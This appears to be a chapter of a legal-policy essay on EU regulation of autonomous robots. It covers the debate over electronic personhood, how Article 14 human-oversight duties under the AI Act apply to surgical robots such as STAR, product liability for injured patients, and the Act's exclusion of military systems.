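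Electronic personhood was one of the options listed in a resolution that did not bind the Commission. Parliament also held that, for now, a human must be responsible rather than a robot. It added that a trainer's responsibility should increase with the robot's autonomy and the length of its training. This fits badly with electronic personhood, which would transfer liability from people to robots.

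### A legal device or a claim about agency

A legal person is anything, such as a company, that can own property, make contracts, and sue or be sued in its own name. A robot could be made an "electronic person" in the same way, and nobody would have to decide whether it had a mind. The robot would have a registration number and a fund, and an injured patient would claim against the fund without having to find out whether the programmer, the manufacturer or the hospital had made the mistake.

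But the phrase could also mean that the robot should pay because it was the one that acted, just as an adult who breaks a window should pay for it. That would treat the robot as an agent whose actions are its own, which would require something like personal autonomy.

The resolution supports both interpretations. The proposals for funds and a register suggest a legal device. But Parliament also wrote that the more autonomous robots are, the less people can regard them as "simple tools" in the hands of others, and that their autonomy raises the question of their nature. Purely technological autonomy gives no obvious reason to ask that question.

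### The experts' letter and the ethics group's statement

Nathalie Nevejans, a French lecturer in law, organised an open letter against legal personality for robots. She explained in SIDO Lyon's *Robotics and AI Open Letter to the European Commission* (2018) that the Commission was drafting its first artificial intelligence strategy and might include the proposal. By April 2018 more than 150 experts in robotics, law, medicine and ethics had signed, according to Euronews (2018), and the number later passed 200.

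Some of their objections were technical. The Irish Times' *Robotics experts tell EU to stop relying on science fiction* reported that they thought Parliament had overestimated what robots could do and had a "superficial understanding" of their unpredictability and ability to learn. Their legal objections concerned what an electronic person could be modelled on. If the model were a human being, robots would acquire rights, such as a right to dignity or to pay, that would conflict with human rights. If it were a company, people would have to represent and direct the robot, according to the letter as quoted in UP' Magazine. A trust would also need a human trustee.

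The European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, which advises the Commission, took a more philosophical approach in its *Statement on Artificial Intelligence, Robotics and ‘Autonomous’ Systems* (2018). The philosopher Jeroen van den Hoven, who helped devise the tracking and tracing conditions, drafted the statement. It defines autonomy as people's capacity to choose rules, goals and purposes for themselves. The group held that only humans have this capacity, so it considered "autonomous" a misnomer for machines and put the word in quotation marks throughout.

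The group concluded that human dignity requires people to be able to intervene meaningfully in matters that concern human beings, and that nobody may shift moral responsibility, "in whatever sense", to a machine. It counted the obligation to compensate for damage as one of those senses, so its second conclusion rules out electronic persons even as a legal device.

### Companies lack personal autonomy too

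If a thing without personal autonomy could never owe compensation, as the ethics group's argument implies, then companies could not owe it either. A company has no self-awareness or conscience, yet courts routinely order companies to pay damages. Some philosophers, including Christian List and Philip Pettit, argue that an organisation can be an agent with aims distinct from its members' aims, but courts hold companies liable without settling that question.

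A robot's lack of personal autonomy is a good reason not to blame it, punish it or give it human rights, but it is not a reason to oppose attaching a fund to the robot and calling the arrangement a legal person.

The letter's comparison with companies is more useful because it identifies a difference between companies and robots. Directors can read a judgment, dismiss a careless manager and withdraw a dangerous product, and they have reason to because they and the shareholders lose money when the company has to pay. A robot loses nothing it cares about when its fund shrinks. Lawmakers could appoint a person to manage the fund, but that person would do all the work, and calling the robot a person would add little to ordinary insurance.

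It could also leave patients worse off. If a robot with a fund of €1 million injures a patient whose care will cost €3 million, and only the robot is liable, the patient receives a third of what he needs. The manufacturer keeps its profits and has less reason to make the next model safer. The European Economic and Social Committee, which advises the EU's institutions, had opposed legal status for robots on these grounds in May 2017. Courts sometimes make the owners of an underfunded company pay its debts, and lawmakers could write a similar rule for robots, but the more often it applied, the less purpose the electronic person would serve.

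Official opinion settled on this practical objection. On the day the ethics group's statement appeared, the European Commission (2018) invited applications for an expert group on liability and new technologies. The experts concluded in 2019 that robots did not need legal personality, because existing people and organisations could be held responsible for the harm robots caused. Parliament itself said in October 2020 that legal personality for AI systems was unnecessary.

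### When a surgical robot counts as high-risk

The EU's main law on artificial intelligence, the AI Act of 2024, imposes its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems. A surgical robot's software is high-risk only if it counts as AI under the Act, meaning that it infers from its inputs how to produce its outputs, and is either a medical device itself or a safety component of one. The device must also be one that medical device law requires an independent body to assess before it goes on sale, as is the case for nearly all devices outside the lowest risk class.

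*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) amended the Act in July and narrowed what counts as a safety component. Software meant only for convenience or automation no longer counts as having a safety function. But a component still qualifies if its failure would endanger someone's health, as the failure of software that places stitches in an intestine clearly would.

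These conditions don't mention a robot's level of autonomy. ROBODOC mills bone by itself, but if its software only follows rules that engineers wrote, the Act probably doesn't apply to it. A level 1 robot that only restrains the surgeon's hand could be high-risk if a neural network sets the boundary of the forbidden region. This distinction makes some sense because a learned boundary is harder to check than ROBODOC's plan, but it can also leave a highly autonomous robot outside the Act's oversight rules.

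Such a machine must still comply with medical device law. Its manufacturer must produce clinical evidence, report serious incidents, and reduce the risk of user error, taking users' training into account. Device law has no general article on human oversight like the one in the AI Act.

### Article 14 applied to STAR

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires manufacturers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them during use, and it lists what the overseer must be able to do. If a company sold European hospitals a robot based on the 2022 version of STAR, the robot would count as AI under the Act because of its neural network.

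The surgeon must be able to understand the robot's capacities and limitations and monitor it for faults. The company would have to tell her how often the network is wrong about the patient's breathing, how often a stitch needs correcting, and which kinds of patient the tests left out.

The surgeon must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name. This requirement is weaker than it seems, because a surgeon can know about automation bias and still approve a plan without checking it properly. Article 14 doesn't explicitly require anyone to measure how many faults a surgeon catches, although it is hard to see how else a company could show that oversight is effective.

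The next clause concerns interpreting the robot's output correctly. STAR's display or instructions should make clear that its plans do not account for blood supply. A learned policy like SRT-H's would be harder to interpret. The Act mentions interpretation tools but does not require a robot to explain its decisions.

The surgeon must be free not to use the robot, and to disregard, override or reverse its output. With STAR, she could reject both stitching plans, remove a bad stitch or sew the join by hand. With the robot that operated on rabbits, she would have to override a cut before the current came on.

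Finally, she must be able to interrupt the robot with a stop button or something similar, and the robot must stop in a safe state. Which state is safe depends on what the robot is doing. If STAR's needle is halfway through the bowel, cutting the power might leave the thread pulling on the tissue, so the robot should hold still and release the tension.

The hospital must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The 2026 amendments kept the requirement that overseers be competent but weakened a separate duty to train staff in AI. Under that duty, hospitals need only support their staff's learning, without guaranteeing that anyone reaches a particular level.

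Article 14 lets a surgeon be on the loop, meaning that a robot may begin by default provided she can step in. In 2017, the European Parliament called for stricter control, with a human surgeon always making the initial plan and the final decision to carry it out. A robot for burst aneurysms that nobody could stop would be difficult to reconcile even with Article 14. Its manufacturer might argue that the Act requires only appropriate and proportionate oversight, adjusted to the risk, the system's autonomy and the context. No court has yet had to decide this.

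### Dates and the dispute over device law

The European Union postponed the duties for AI in medical devices from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 because the technical standards were late.

Models already on sale by then are exempt until their design changes significantly. A company that lawfully sells one unit of a robot before that date can keep selling identical ones without meeting Article 14. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed, though it isn't obvious that a public hospital counts as an authority. The exemption also gives manufacturers a reason to put off design improvements, including some that would make a robot easier to supervise.

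Manufacturers will have to satisfy both the AI Act and device law, normally through one combined assessment. Parliament voted in March 2026 to move medical devices to the part of the Act that would have applied its requirements to them only through device legislation. Member state governments wanted both laws to apply side by side, and their position prevailed, according to the industry association MedTech Europe. As a compromise, the Commission must specify by August 2027 where device law already gives equal protection, so that duties under the AI Act can be reduced. The Commission may limit Article 14, among other provisions, but cutting much of that article would be hard to justify because device law has no close equivalent.

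The dispute has moved to a revision of medical device law. The law firm Taylor Wessing notes that the Commission's December 2025 proposal would make the device rules the primary framework. On 3 December 2026, Parliament's health committee backed removing the duplicate requirements, according to Calea Europeană's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale*. The committee wants the Commission to write tailored rules for AI devices and medical institutions to have rules on human oversight of high-risk AI devices. Patients would lose a good deal of protection if the new rules imposed only a general duty to manage risks, but little if they reproduced Article 14's five abilities.

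### What American regulators have cleared

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does not grade surgical robots by autonomy either. It clears most of them by comparing them with devices already on the market. In their 2024 review, Lee and colleagues, who count the da Vinci as level 1, graded the 49 robots that it cleared between 2015 and 2023:

| Level | Robots cleared | Share |
|---|---|---|
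| 1 | 42 | 86% |
| 2 | 4 | 8% |
| 3 | 3 | 6% |
| 4 or 5 | 0 | 0% |

The FDA recognised only two of the 49 as using machine learning, though more manufacturers claimed it in their marketing. Article 14 might therefore apply to few of these robots if they were sold in Europe. The table also counts each model once, although surgeons use the da Vinci far more than most of the others. Robots probably act by themselves in a smaller share of operations than the table suggests.

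### Who pays for an injury

The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products that go on the market after 9 December 2026, the deadline for member states to write it into national law. The 1985 directive still governs older products. Under both, a manufacturer must compensate people injured by its defective product even if the manufacturer was not careless. The new directive makes clear that software, including AI software, is a product. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, a patient can claim against the importer.

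If a defective STAR misplaces a stitch, the surgeon fails to notice, and the join leaks, the manufacturer owes the patient full compensation, even if the surgeon should have caught the mistake. The manufacturer may be able to recover part of the money from the hospital afterwards. This partly answers the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, which asked whether people would become moral "crumple zones", placed beside machines only to absorb liability.

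The patient must still prove the defect, the injury and the causal link between them, but the directive makes this easier. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. The court must presume a defect if the robot broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of injury, so a missing stop button could help decide a case. If the technology is so complex that proof is excessively difficult, the patient may need to show only that a defect was likely. The manufacturer can then try to rebut the presumption.

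The directive also requires courts to consider the ability of a product, such as a robot, to keep learning after its sale. The preamble states that a manufacturer who designs a product capable of unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes. This avoids Matthias's question about fairness, because the manufacturer has to pay whether or not it deserves blame. However, manufacturers can often escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available at the time.

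Some patients will still get nothing from the manufacturer. A robot is defective only if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires. If STAR's makers warned that one stitch in three might need correcting, a bad stitch may not prove a defect. The patient would then have to show under national law that the surgeon or hospital was at fault, as the woman in the German ROBODOC case tried to do. In 2022 the Commission proposed a law to make such claims easier when AI was involved, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025. A compensation fund like the one Parliament suggested in 2017 could have paid these patients without making robots legal persons.

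### The exclusion of military systems

The AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. According to the preamble, this is mainly because national security remains the responsibility of each member state and international law is a more suitable framework for AI used with lethal force.

As a result, the Act gives more protection to a patient whose bowel is being stitched by a robot than to civilians living under a loitering munition. An army that buys the munition has no duty under the Act to let an operator stop it, to warn her about automation bias or to show her how to interpret its output. The Patriot crews lacked these safeguards in 2003. The Act doesn't require them for military software that only recommends targets either. The law of war still applies, but governments have not agreed on how much human control it requires.

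The exclusion depends on a system's use rather than its design. If a company sold the munition's image-recognition software to a police force, the Act would apply to that use. A robot like the one DARPA wants for stopping bleeding would probably be high-risk in a civilian hospital, but it might fall outside the Act if only army medics used it. A wounded soldier, though, has as much interest as any other patient in someone being able to stop the robot.

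EU law requires meaningful human control of weapons in one place, the rules of the European Defence Fund, which pays for military research. The fund may not support the development of lethal autonomous weapons that allow no meaningful human control over selecting and attacking human targets. Member states can still develop such weapons with their own money or buy them elsewhere.
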